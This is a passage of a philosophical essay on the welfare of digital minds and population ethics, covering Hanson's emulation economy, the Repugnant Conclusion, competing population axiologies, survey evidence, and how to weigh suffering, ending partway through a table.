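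Some improvements in quality might take almost no extra resources. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a digital mind's mood would be easy to adjust with digital equivalents of drugs or neurosurgery. Beautiful surroundings would also take fairly few resources, so emulations could work in mountaintop palaces or beside lagoons. If such changes could raise a life from +5 to +60 without using more computing power, there would be no trade-off, and the same 3,000 units would support 3,000 excellent lives.

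The claim that digital lives could be made better without reducing their number is most plausible if hedonism is true. Objective-list goods such as deep knowledge and difficult achievements seem to need more computation, since they presumably require a capable mind and a good deal of time. An objective-list theorist is therefore more likely to have to choose between more lives and better ones.

The length of each life raises a similar problem. Forethought points out that each extra year might add less than the last to how well a life goes overall. On the total view, choosing a small population of extraordinarily long-lived beings over a larger population of shorter-lived ones would then lose most of the possible value. But on a critical-level view, a future of happy but very short lives might be bad, because each life would have too little welfare to reach the critical level.

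Forethought also argues that the best uses of resources are probably far better than almost all the others. It compares the distribution of their value to those of wealth and city size, where a few cases are enormously larger than the rest. Some people report experiences that seem to them worth years of ordinary life. Dostoevsky, for example, wrote that a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years. Forethought doubts that he would have made the trade, but it cites a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

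It isn't clear how meaningful such ratings are, and the survey didn't measure the resources needed to produce the experiences in a computer. But if Forethought is right, a civilization could run an immense number of happy digital people and still achieve only a small part of what its resources allowed. On the total view, it should find the most efficient arrangement and repeat it as many times as possible, if copies are worth as much as originals.

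### Hanson's emulation economy

In these examples, somebody chooses which lives to run based on their welfare. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a world in which the labor market determines which lives are run. He assumes that scientists learn to emulate human brains cheaply before anyone builds human-level AI another way, and he uses standard economics and other sciences to predict how these emulations, or "ems", would live.

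Ems are easy to copy, which drives down their wages. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by Scott Alexander, gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming jobs by finding one very smart and hard-working person and copying her a thousand times. Employers can keep making copies as long as each one earns more than its hardware costs, so wages fall towards that cost. Hanson expects that once about a thousand people have been scanned, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

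The ems' lives would depend greatly on how close these wages are to subsistence. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says that wages would barely cover the cost of an em's existence. Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book in *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether he means 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, and thinks he hints at 50. Suppose an em has to pay for its hardware at all hours but earns money only while it works. If its hourly wage is 1 percent above the hourly cost, it must work about 99 percent of the time. At 50 percent above, it can take a third of its time off. Hanson guesses that ems might work 12 hours of each day they experience. The reviewer adds that one could just as well describe ems as rich people with high living expenses.

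Other economists have found similar results without emulations. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers the same danger for human workers who compete with artificial general intelligence, but notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation.

Hanson thinks the lives of ems could be worth living despite their poverty. An em on subsistence wages doesn't go hungry or get ill, and it spends its leisure in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds. Employers would copy only the most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and Hanson says productive people tend to be happier. He concludes that the em world does well when judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living. He also points out that nearly all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few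 hundred years ago. This is less reassuring than he seems to intend, unless one already thinks most of those people had good lives.

Most ems would also be short-lived. Hanson expects "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and end or retire by the evening, to do most of the work, and many of their tasks would last only about an hour of experienced time. He says ems would think of ending a spur as choosing not to remember something, not as death. Alexander describes how an employer could use such copies to make workers feel rested. One em goes on vacation every day, and each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for a day and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant vacation, although 99.9 percent of the ems are at work at any moment. For a hedonist, the remembered vacations add to a copy's welfare only so far as they improve its mood during its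 single working day.

The bigger question is whether that day would be pleasant. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to answer this by imagining how we would feel in the ems' position, because investors would choose the ems' moods to get the highest return. The ems would be happy if, and only if, happy workers were the most productive. The important difference between Hanson's world and the fixed-budget example is that investors would compare lives by their earnings per unit of hardware. Even if a life at +60 cost no more than a life at +5, they would choose the happier life only if it made the em more productive.

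In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that a moderately cheerful mood has served humans well. But Bostrom warns that a mood that was useful to hunter-gatherers may not be useful to an em in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed other people that one was healthy and in good standing. If so, competition could favor a bleaker mood once that signal stopped mattering. Employers might get the most from workers with an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom says we don't know whether this would happen, and that the era could be "quite paradisiacal" if joyful eagerness turned out to be the best state for work.

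Hanson's claim that productive people are happier doesn't settle how happy ems would be, because it describes people whose moods nobody has engineered. He expects engineers to have a thousand useful adjustments to em minds by the time wages fall.

The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why the owners of ems wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death to make them work harder. Hanson observes in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that modern employers avoid it because their workers would quit. In a second Econlib post, Hanson says that slaves have not been known for high productivity, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labor. He thinks the best comparison for ems is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, who aren't motivated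 by torture. Caplan answers that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of death and succeeded quickly. He adds that owners would know very accurately what each em could do, so they could punish poor work without wasting punishments on workers already doing their best.

Caplan's example shows that terror can coexist with difficult intellectual work, but not that the scientists would have done worse without it. He also thinks owners would copy the most docile and uncomplaining workers they could find, and such workers would hardly need threats. His argument is strongest where ems cannot leave. Hanson expects slavery to be unattractive because wages would already be near subsistence, so an owner would save very little by not paying them. He also thinks ems would usually have a right to suicide. Bostrom recommends giving digital workers some means of escape if their lives become worse than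 nothing, and keeping someone able to intervene. A right to exit would prevent some of the worst lives, but only if owners hadn't removed the desire to use it.

Alexander accepts that ems might be perfectly content, but he still dislikes the prospect. He finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. But he thinks we value more than contentment, and he compares the em world to *Brave New World*. He also expects more extreme changes than Hanson does. Employers could suppress sexual desire, keep every worker on the equivalent of a powerful stimulant, and control workers' reward centers. Workers would then never have, or want to have, a thought about anything but the task in front of them.

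In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that this would be bad for business, because workers who take breaks get more done, people whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and love and sex help people form relationships that are useful at work. He says Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person employers would want to copy as he is. Hanson adds that we already admire workaholics, so it would be odd to see no value in ems who resemble them.

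This is a good reply to the claim that a life of work must be empty, and an objective-list theorist could find a lot to value in such a life. But it gives us reason to expect friendship and idle thought to survive only as long as they are economically useful. Hanson offers no long-term assurances, and his argument relies on the assumption that brains are too complicated for more than limited adjustments.

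If engineers learned to make the workers that Alexander describes, hedonists and objective-list theorists would disagree about them as they do about the happiness machines. A worker whose employer kept its reward center switched on might feel wonderful. It would presumably say that its life was going well, but the employer could have selected or altered it to say so. Forethought makes a similar point about whole societies, whose members could engineer their own preferences until they were highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

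Bostrom describes a further stage in which the workers are no longer conscious. Pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate an artificial mind, and competition could favor designs that resemble human brains less and less. A hedonist would put the total welfare of such an economy at zero, however many workers it contained. A desire theorist who didn't think welfare requires consciousness might still say that some workers were doing very well, which is a good reason to doubt that version of the theory.

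## Can enough barely good lives outweigh fewer excellent ones?

On the total view, world A, with a trillion people at +90, is better than world B, with ten trillion at +5, only because B is too small. Each extra person in B adds 5 to its total, so B becomes better than A once it has more than 18 trillion people. Making A larger or happier would only raise that threshold.

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that enough barely good lives can outweigh fewer excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave it that name, and his original 1984 statement compares at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life with a much larger population whose lives are "barely worth living".

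For a digital mind, a welfare level of +5 could describe very different lives. One mind might spend eighty years mildly content with little to do. Another might have great joys that only just outweigh its miseries. A third might live for a single wonderful afternoon, like Hanson's short-lived copies. Someone who finds a galaxy of long, dull lives repugnant may not object to a galaxy of short, wonderful ones, but the total view values them equally if they contain the same number of lives at the same welfare level.

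### The Mere Addition Paradox

If the total view were the only route to the Repugnant Conclusion, its critics could simply reject that view. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox gets there from weaker assumptions. With simulated people, it goes like this:

1. Start with A, a trillion people at +90. On separate computers, engineers create another trillion people at +1. The two groups never learn of each other, nobody in A loses anything, and the new people have lives worth living. It is hard to see how creating them could make the outcome worse.
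2. The average is now 45.5. The engineers move computing power from one group to the other until everyone is at +46. The same two trillion people now have more welfare in total, more on average, and perfect equality, so this seems better than the unequal arrangement.
3. If the equal population is better than the unequal one, and the unequal one is no worse than A, then two trillion people at +46 are better than a trillion at +90.

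The engineers can repeat this process. In each round shown in the table, they double the population by adding lives at +1, then give everyone the same welfare, half a point above the average.

| Round | People | Average before leveling | Everyone's welfare after leveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 trillion | – | +90 |
| 1 | 2 trillion | 45.5 | +46 |
| 2 | 4 trillion | 23.5 | +24 |
| 3 | 8 trillion | 12.5 | +13 |
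| 4 | 16 trillion | 7 | +7.5 |
| 5 | 32 trillion | 4.25 | +4.75 |

After five rounds, everyone is slightly worse off than the people in B, yet each round seemed to be an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that the argument assumes any two populations are comparable, so that either one is better than the other or they are equally good.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives a version he calls the Benign Addition Proof, in which the original people also gain. Suppose the engineers raise everyone in A from +90 to +91 and also create 99 trillion people at +1. This benefits everyone who already existed, so it looks better than A, not merely no worse. The average is now +1.9. If the engineers then level everyone at +2, the argument has shown in a single round that 100 trillion people at +2 are better than A.

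Because Huemer's argument needs only a single round, it avoids a recent objection to arguments that proceed by many steps. In *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, Broome argues that some of these arguments, including an important one of Parfit's, are invalid. Suppose we accept only that for every population, some larger population at some lower welfare level is better. The drops in welfare might keep shrinking, from +90 to +70, then +60, then +55, so that the series approaches +50 and never gets below it. An argument that relies only on this premise therefore has a gap. Huemer's version doesn't have this gap, because adding enough lives at +1 brings the average as close to +1 as we like.

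### Four ways to value a population

Most attempts to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion replace the total view with another formula. In this table, N is the number of lives, W is their average welfare, and the critical level is 10. A variable-value view multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly towards a limit, here a trillion.

| View | Value of a population | A | B | C |
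|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × W | 9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ | −10¹⁴ |
| Average | W | 90 | 5 | −1 |
| Critical-level | N × (W − 10) | 8 × 10¹³ | −5 × 10¹³ | −1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Variable-value | W × N ÷ (1 + N/10¹²) | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹² | −9.9 × 10¹¹ |

Scores can't be compared across rows, but every view ranks A first and C last. The rankings differ when the populations change. For instance, the average, critical-level and variable-value views all reject the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox. They imply that adding a trillion people at +1 makes A worse, even though those people are glad to exist and harm nobody.

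The total view is attractive because the value a good life adds, or a bad life takes away, doesn't depend on how many other people exist. The view's worst consequence is the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

On the average view, no number of lives at +5 could be better than A. This fits the idea that a civilization should aim to be excellent and not just big. But if a thousand simulated people were in torment at −90, creating another thousand at −70 would raise the average to −80. On the average view that is an improvement, even though it only adds more people in agony. The view also implies that adding someone with a wonderful life at +80 would make A worse. These examples are a large part of why few philosophers accept it.

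A critical-level view adds up welfare as the total view does, but first subtracts a fixed critical level from each life. If the level is 10, each life in B counts as −5, so enlarging B makes the outcome worse even though those lives are worth living. On this view, a trillion people in torment at −90 score −10¹⁴, and so do 20 trillion people at +5. Adding one more person at +5 makes the second population worse than the first, although everyone in it has a life worth living. Philosophers call this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Any positive critical level leads to it if there are enough people with welfare between zero and that level.

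Lowering the level makes this less shocking, since fewer good lives fall below it, but it also brings the view closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. With a level of 2, B would overtake A at about 2.9 × 10¹³ people, compared with 1.8 × 10¹³ on the total view. Even with a level of 10, slightly more than 8 × 10¹³ people at +11 would be better than A. Thornley argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that critical-level views cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions, whatever level they use.

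Even a low critical level can change what a civilization should build. In the fixed-budget example, setting the level at only 2 was enough to rank 200 excellent lives above 3,000 modest ones, reversing the total view's ranking. MacAskill's preference for a low critical level therefore matters in practice if some designs for digital lives need far fewer resources than others.

Some philosophers think there is no single critical level. On a critical-range view, one population is better than another only if it scores at least as well at every level in the range, and better at some. Thornley compares one person at +5 with three people at +2. At a critical level of 0, the one scores 5 and the three score 6. At a level of 4, the one scores 1 and the three score −6. If the range includes both levels, neither population is better, and they aren't equally good.

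This blocks the Mere Addition Paradox at its last step. With a range from 0 to 10, two trillion people at +46 score higher than A at a level of 0 (9.2 × 10¹³ against 9 × 10¹³) but lower at a level of 10 (7.2 × 10¹³ against 8 × 10¹³), so they are not better than A. The drawback is that adding neutral lives can stop a good population from counting as better than an empty universe. If engineers add to A ten trillion simulated people to whom nothing good or bad ever happens, the result still scores 9 × 10¹³ at a level of 0, but −2 × 10¹³ at a level of 10. A is better than an empty universe until these lives are added, even though nobody in the larger population is suffering and a trillion people are as happy as before. Thornley's own proposal puts the imprecision inside each life, in how much of a good thing it takes to make up for a bad one.

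Variable-value views try to combine the total and average views. In small populations an extra life counts for nearly its full welfare, and in very large ones average welfare is almost all that matters. On the formula in the table, no population at +5 can score more than 5 × 10¹², so none can beat A. But the limit also applies to misery, so a version of C with ten times as many people would be less than one percent worse. A defender could remove the limit for populations with negative average welfare, but it would still apply to miserable people in a world whose average is positive. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) also argue in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* that these views have repugnant implications once they allow even weak forms of mere addition.

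### What the impossibility theorems rule out

It is natural to hope that a cleverer formula would avoid all these results. In 2000, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by welfare can do so if it meets three modest conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
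- For some large number, adding that many people with excellent lives and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding equally many people with barely good lives.

Any theory that accepts all three must also accept at least one of the Repugnant, Sadistic and Anti-Egalitarian Conclusions. The Sadistic Conclusion is that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less welfare.

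The average, critical-level and variable-value views all imply the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose the engineers running A must add either ten trillion people at +5 or a hundred billion people at −50. Adding the people at +5 would lower the average to about 12.7, while adding those at −50 would lower it only to about 77, because there are far fewer of them. On the average view, it is therefore better to create the people in torment. The same is true on the critical-level view in the table, where adding the people at +5 subtracts 5 × 10¹³ and adding those at −50 subtracts only 6 × 10¹². The variable-value formula also ranks the options this way. The total view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

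Later proofs use different conditions. As Budolfson and Spears (2022) summarize the results in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion means rejecting some other attractive principle. Giving up utilitarianism isn't enough because, as Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. Someone who also cares about rights or beauty still has to say whether A or an enlarged B is better when the two are equal in those respects.

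The theorems don't determine which condition to drop, and people have tried dropping several. Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, defends views on which good lives cannot offset bad ones. MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View instead gives less and less value to lives that are nearly alike. Similarly, the forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that adding many barely good lives would seem more appealing if they were all interestingly different.

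### Should a theory have to avoid it?

Another response is to accept that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Greaves and MacAskill, agree on this position. They think the field has spent too much effort on avoiding the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties may turn out to be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about the reasons for their joint position.

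Some philosophers distrust the intuition that barely good lives can't outweigh excellent ones. Nobody has a good feel for numbers like 10¹³, and people are bad at judging how small amounts add up. We may also picture ourselves as members of each population and prefer the one we would rather live in. And the phrase "barely worth living" may make us think of lives that are actually bad. This last worry seems especially relevant to simulated people, since readers will probably picture trillions of minds in a server farm as something grim, even though lives at +5 contain more good than bad.

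Others take the impossibility theorems as an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, because they find the alternatives harder to believe. Parfit came to agree in part, writing late in his career that it had been a "mistake" to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seemed implausible. That is fair, but it gives the total view only limited support, because a defender of a critical level could ask for the same tolerance towards the Sadistic Conclusion. The choice then depends on which result is harder to accept, and there the total view has an advantage. To many people, preferring to create tormented people rather than happy ones will seem worse than preferring a very large number of slightly happy people to a smaller number of very happy ones.

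For population policy on Earth, it is reasonable to argue that the Repugnant Conclusion may never matter in practice because the enormous population it requires could never exist. The argument is much less reasonable for longtermists. Newberry's estimate for the Solar System allows for 10²³ digital lives per century, several billion times as many as B would need to overtake A.

A better reason to expect few repugnant recommendations is that lives take resources to run, which the Repugnant Conclusion leaves out when it compares populations. With a fixed amount of computing power, a total utilitarian would choose lives at +5 over lives at +90 only if each took less than an eighteenth as much computing power to run. Nobody knows whether they would. Forethought thinks that on the total view, the ideal future might well contain vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, so a small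 population of high-welfare lives would have almost none of the achievable value. On critical-level or variable-value views, the opposite could be true.

Forethought also describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, safe and wonderfully happy. On Newberry's figures, that is about a trillionth of the number of minds the Solar System could support. If all those minds could be just as happy, the utopia would achieve almost none of the possible value on the total view, but it would be just as good as the larger population on the average view.

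After Spears (2021) announced the joint statement on the Effective Altruism Forum as one of its 29 signatories, some readers complained that it offered few new arguments and amounted to an appeal to authority. He replied that it took a substantive position and that such collaborative statements are common in other fields. The readers have a point about novelty, as the statement mostly collects arguments that its signatories had already published, but those arguments don't depend on how many people signed.

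### What people think when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked thousands of people, nearly all of them Americans recruited online, to compare imaginary populations. Four of their nine experiments tested whether people care about total welfare or average welfare.

One experiment kept average happiness fixed and varied the number of people. Its 789 participants compared civilizations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortage of resources. They answered on a scale from 1, a strong preference for the smaller civilization, to 7, a strong preference for the larger. When everyone in both civilizations was happy, participants on average preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, with a mean answer of 5.12. The mean fell to 4.33 for ten million people against one million, and to 3.71, a slight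 preference for the smaller civilization, for ten billion against one billion. When everyone was unhappy, participants on average preferred the smaller civilization in every comparison, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

When participants were asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, the median answer was 1.5 million people. That answer doesn't fit the average view, which would make size irrelevant, or the total view, which always favors more happy people. Some participants mentioned crowding in their comments, even though the instructions had ruled it out.

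In another experiment, 825 people compared populations that differed in size but had the same total happiness. For example, one population had 4,000 people at +60 and the other had 6,000 at +40, on a scale from −100 to +100, so both totaled 240,000. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier population, with a mean rating of 2.28 across three such comparisons, where 4 was neutral. Only 47 percent correctly said that the totals were equal, but those who did showed the same pattern.

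In the most revealing experiment, participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with various larger populations at lower levels. The researchers told some participants to go with their gut reaction and others to think carefully. These are the mean answers for happy populations. Answers above 4 favor the larger population.

| Larger population | Its total, compared with 1,000 people at +100 | Gut reaction | Reflection |
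|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 times as much | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People were willing to give up a little quality for a hundredfold increase in numbers, and were roughly indifferent when the level dropped to +70. But they preferred a thousand blissful people even to a billion happy people at +50. This is far stronger than rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, because a life at +50 is halfway to the best possible and much better than one barely worth living.

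It is hard to treat this as a considered judgment. Multiplying the larger population by ten thousand, from 100,000 to a billion, moved the average answer by only about a quarter of a point. We would expect such a small change if people barely registered the size of the numbers, as the signatories of the joint statement suspected. Reflection also moved people towards the total view in every row, but not very far, and most of the answers at +50 still conflicted with total utilitarianism.

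In a further experiment, participants thought it better to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average. This is surprising, because philosophers usually cite this implication as a reason to reject the average view. Caviola and colleagues also found that participants' preference for the better total grew stronger when they were prompted to reflect. Overall, the experiments suggest that people care about both quality and number, but give little support to any particular way of combining them.

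### The people who exist anyway

So far A, B and C have each been the whole universe. In reality, anyone creating a digital civilization would be adding it to a universe that already contains a great many lives. This can change how the average view ranks A, B and C, but it makes no difference on the total or critical-level view, where a life's contribution doesn't depend on who else exists.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call the people and animals who will have existed whatever we choose the "background population". Suppose it contains Z lives with an average welfare of c. Adding n lives at welfare level w changes the overall average by:

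n × (w − c) ÷ (Z + n)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator barely depends on n. The change is then proportional to n × (w − c), which is the critical-level formula with the background average as the critical level. So an average utilitarian with a large enough background makes the same choices as a critical-level utilitarian. Tarsney and Thomas prove that this also holds for variable-value views. Various egalitarian theories similarly converge on views that add up welfare while giving extra weight to the worse off.

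On the average view, which of two options is better can depend on background lives that neither option affects. In one example, ten people have a welfare level of +1, and we can either raise them all to +2 or leave them as they are and create a hundred new people at +1.5. If nobody else exists, helping the ten is better on the average view, because the average would be 2 rather than about 1.45. If there are also a million lives at 0, helping the ten raises total welfare by 10, while creating the new people raises it by 150. Since the population is about a million either way, creating the new people raises the average about fifteen times as much. If the background lives were at +2 instead, creating the hundred people would lower the average.

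The same thing happens to A and B. Suppose B has 20 trillion people, so that it ranks above A on the total view. Without background lives, the average view ranks A above B, by 90 to 5. But once there are more than 1.7 × 10¹⁴ background lives at zero, it ranks B above A. The average view then implies that we should add a huge number of barely good lives instead of a smaller number of excellent ones, which is most of what its supporters were trying to avoid. If the background average is well above zero, the view can instead imply a version of the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

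Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant Conclusions*, argue from cases like this that no view escapes every form of the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the conclusion therefore cannot help us choose between theories. This seems slightly too strong, because a theory that always accepts the trade still differs somewhat from one that accepts it only against certain backgrounds. But their argument does weaken the case for abandoning the total view merely to avoid the trade.

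To estimate the size of the real background population, Tarsney and Thomas start with a low estimate of 10¹¹ wild mammals alive at any time and suppose that a tenth of them die each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Someone might object that a mouse should not count as a whole welfare subject. Counting each mammal as one-fiftieth reduces the first figure to about 10¹⁶, and weighting by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³. This last figure would be too small to make the average view prefer B.

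Most of these animals were small and died young, so their average welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is negative, an average utilitarian would count adding some lives that are slightly worse than nothing as an improvement to the world.

Tarsney and Thomas then ask how much the average view should care about human extinction and similar catastrophes. In their example, ten billion people are alive at a welfare level of +1, and 10¹⁷ future people at +2 will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe that has a 50 percent chance of happening. With no background population, reducing that chance by one in a billion justifies a sacrifice of only two billionths of a point per living person. With a background of 10¹³ lives at zero, it justifies a sacrifice two thousand times as large. With 10²⁰, it justifies about 0.02 points each, or 2 percent of their welfare, which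 is almost exactly the same as on the corresponding critical-level view. Average utilitarians therefore cannot easily ignore arguments from the size of the future.

One response is to count only those whom our choices could still affect, leaving out the dead and the unreachable. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. They also show that two people who follow such a rule and have the same information can bring about an outcome that both consider worse than another available to them.

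Other agents could also exploit the average view. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that we are average utilitarians, while total utilitarians live in the Andromeda galaxy. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of bland lives with welfare close to zero and send us the evidence. We would then have to choose as total utilitarians would, because the background average would be near zero. Tarsney and Thomas don't consider this a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

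Earth's past contains too few lives to produce this convergence for the largest digital futures. Suppose one future contains 10³⁰ digital lives at +90 and another contains 10³² at +5. The total view ranks the barely good lives higher, because their total welfare is 5 × 10³², compared with 9 × 10³¹ for the excellent lives. Against a background of 10²⁰ animals, the average view still ranks the excellent lives higher, because either digital population would almost entirely determine the average. The average view would still give weight to whether such a future exists, but that weight would be roughly proportional to the size of the background, not the number of digital lives.

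A background population large enough to change this would have to come from elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe seems to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if advanced civilizations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our influence. If those civilizations contain 10³⁴ lives with an average welfare of zero, the average view ranks the 10³² barely good lives above the excellent ones. If the distant lives average +50 instead, the ranking reverses, and every life at +5 counts as a loss because it lowers the average. An average utilitarian choosing between the quality and number of simulated lives would therefore need to know how many aliens there are and how happy they are.

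## How much suffering can good lives make up for?

The Repugnant Conclusion involves only lives worth living, but a large digital civilization would probably also contain some terrible lives. On the total view, enough barely good lives can make up for the terrible ones too.

The total view implies what Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This says that for any population of excellent lives and any number of people in agony, the people in agony and enough people with barely good lives are together better than the excellent population. Population A, a trillion people at +90, has a total of 9 × 10¹³. A trillion people in torment at −90 and 40 trillion at +5 total 1.1 × 10¹⁴, so the total view ranks them higher. With ten trillion people in torment, it would take about 200 trillion at +5.

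A critical level doesn't prevent this. If the level is 10, slightly more than 180 trillion people at +11 would be enough to beat A despite the trillion in torment. Ajantaival points out that the barely good lives might not be mild. Each could include unbearable agony and slightly more bliss, so everyone in the "better" population could be in agony at some time. According to Vinding, MacAskill considers the Very Repugnant Conclusion the strongest objection to the view he favors.

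Arrhenius notes that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion because they think suffering matters more than happiness. A later version of his impossibility theorem has five conditions, one of which rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Another requires that raising some large number of people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for making one other person's life slightly worse, however bad it already is. This sounds reasonable if that person's life goes from good to slightly less good, but it is much harder to accept if they are already in agony, and many people who give special importance to suffering would reject it in that case.

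### Neutrality and the Asymmetry

Another way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that barely good lives add any value. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this intuition of neutrality, adding someone with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The Asymmetry combines this with the claim that adding a miserable life makes the outcome worse. Doubling a digital population would then be no improvement even if everyone in it were perfectly happy, and it could make things worse if some were miserable.

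In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) thinks neutrality about adding happy people is credible only if it is restricted to cases where no other outcome would be better for those same people. Creating a trillion simulated people at +5 would not be neutral if the engineers could have given the same people lives at +90. This restriction makes the quality of lives matter without giving their number any value. But a mind designed for a life at +90 might be a different person from one designed for +5, and then the restriction would not rule out neutrality.

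"Neutral" is also hard to define. Mogensen explains in *Do not go gentle* that it can't mean that adding a happy person is exactly as good as not adding them, because then creating someone at +5 would be exactly as good as creating the same person at +90. Adding a happy person must therefore be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as not adding them.

This makes neutrality "greedy", in John Broome's phrase, because adding neutral lives can keep a bad change from counting as worse overall. Suppose engineers create a trillion happy people but lower the welfare of everyone in A by one point. That loss alone would make A worse. But the new lives can't be ranked against their absence, so the combined result may not count as worse than A. Similarly, happy lives might stop a few miserable ones from making a population worse than no population at all, even though the happy lives have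 no positive value. Mogensen uses this to argue that the Asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

Critics of neutrality have another argument, which compares four outcomes. The numbers are welfare levels, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | +5 | −2 | – | – |
| X | +5 | – | +2 | +2 |
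| Y | +5 | +2 | +2 | – |
| Z | +5 | −2 | +8 | – |

X and Y have the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. Y and Z contain the same people, and Z has more welfare, so Z seems better than Y and therefore better than X. If X were better than W, Z would be better than W too. But Z only adds a happy Cleo to W, which is no improvement under neutrality. So X can't be better than W, even though it replaces a miserable life with two good ones.

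This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks Cleo's gain can make up for Ben's misery. Someone who gives priority to suffering can block the argument by denying that Z is better than Y. But this commits them to more than the Asymmetry, because it concerns how to weigh happiness against suffering among people who exist either way.

In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding rejects MacAskill's argument from symmetry between creating miserable lives and creating happy ones. He argues that a person in agony has a problem, while a happy person who never comes into existence isn't deprived of anything. MacAskill also asks readers to imagine happy children who go on to live rewarding lives, and to consider whether the world is better for their existence. Vinding objects that this example blurs two questions, because it can be good for existing children to go on living even if it would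 not have been bad for them never to exist.

Vinding says he thought otherwise when he was a classical utilitarian. He reasoned that death is bad and means less conscious life, so failing to create happy people must be bad in the same way. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and thwarted preferences it involves, neither of which a person who is never created can have.

In an online exchange, MacAskill replied that much of his chapter argues against neutrality, partly through the case of the child with migraines. Vinding answered that this case only shows that it is better to create one child than another, not that creating either is better than creating nobody. Vinding is right, because MacAskill also has to assume that if creating a child is neither better nor worse than creating nobody, then the two are equally good, and Setiya rejects that assumption.

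### How much more should suffering count?

A person can think that happy lives add value but that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. The simplest way to give suffering this extra weight is to multiply every negative welfare level by a fixed exchange rate. At a rate of 100, one life at −90 takes away as much value as 100 lives at +90 add.

Suppose one life in every thousand in a digital civilization is terrible, with a value of −90. The table gives the value of each thousand lives at three exchange rates, first if the other 999 lives are excellent and then if they are barely good.

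| Exchange rate | Other lives at +90 | Other lives at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +89,820 | +4,905 |
| 100 | +80,910 | −4,005 |
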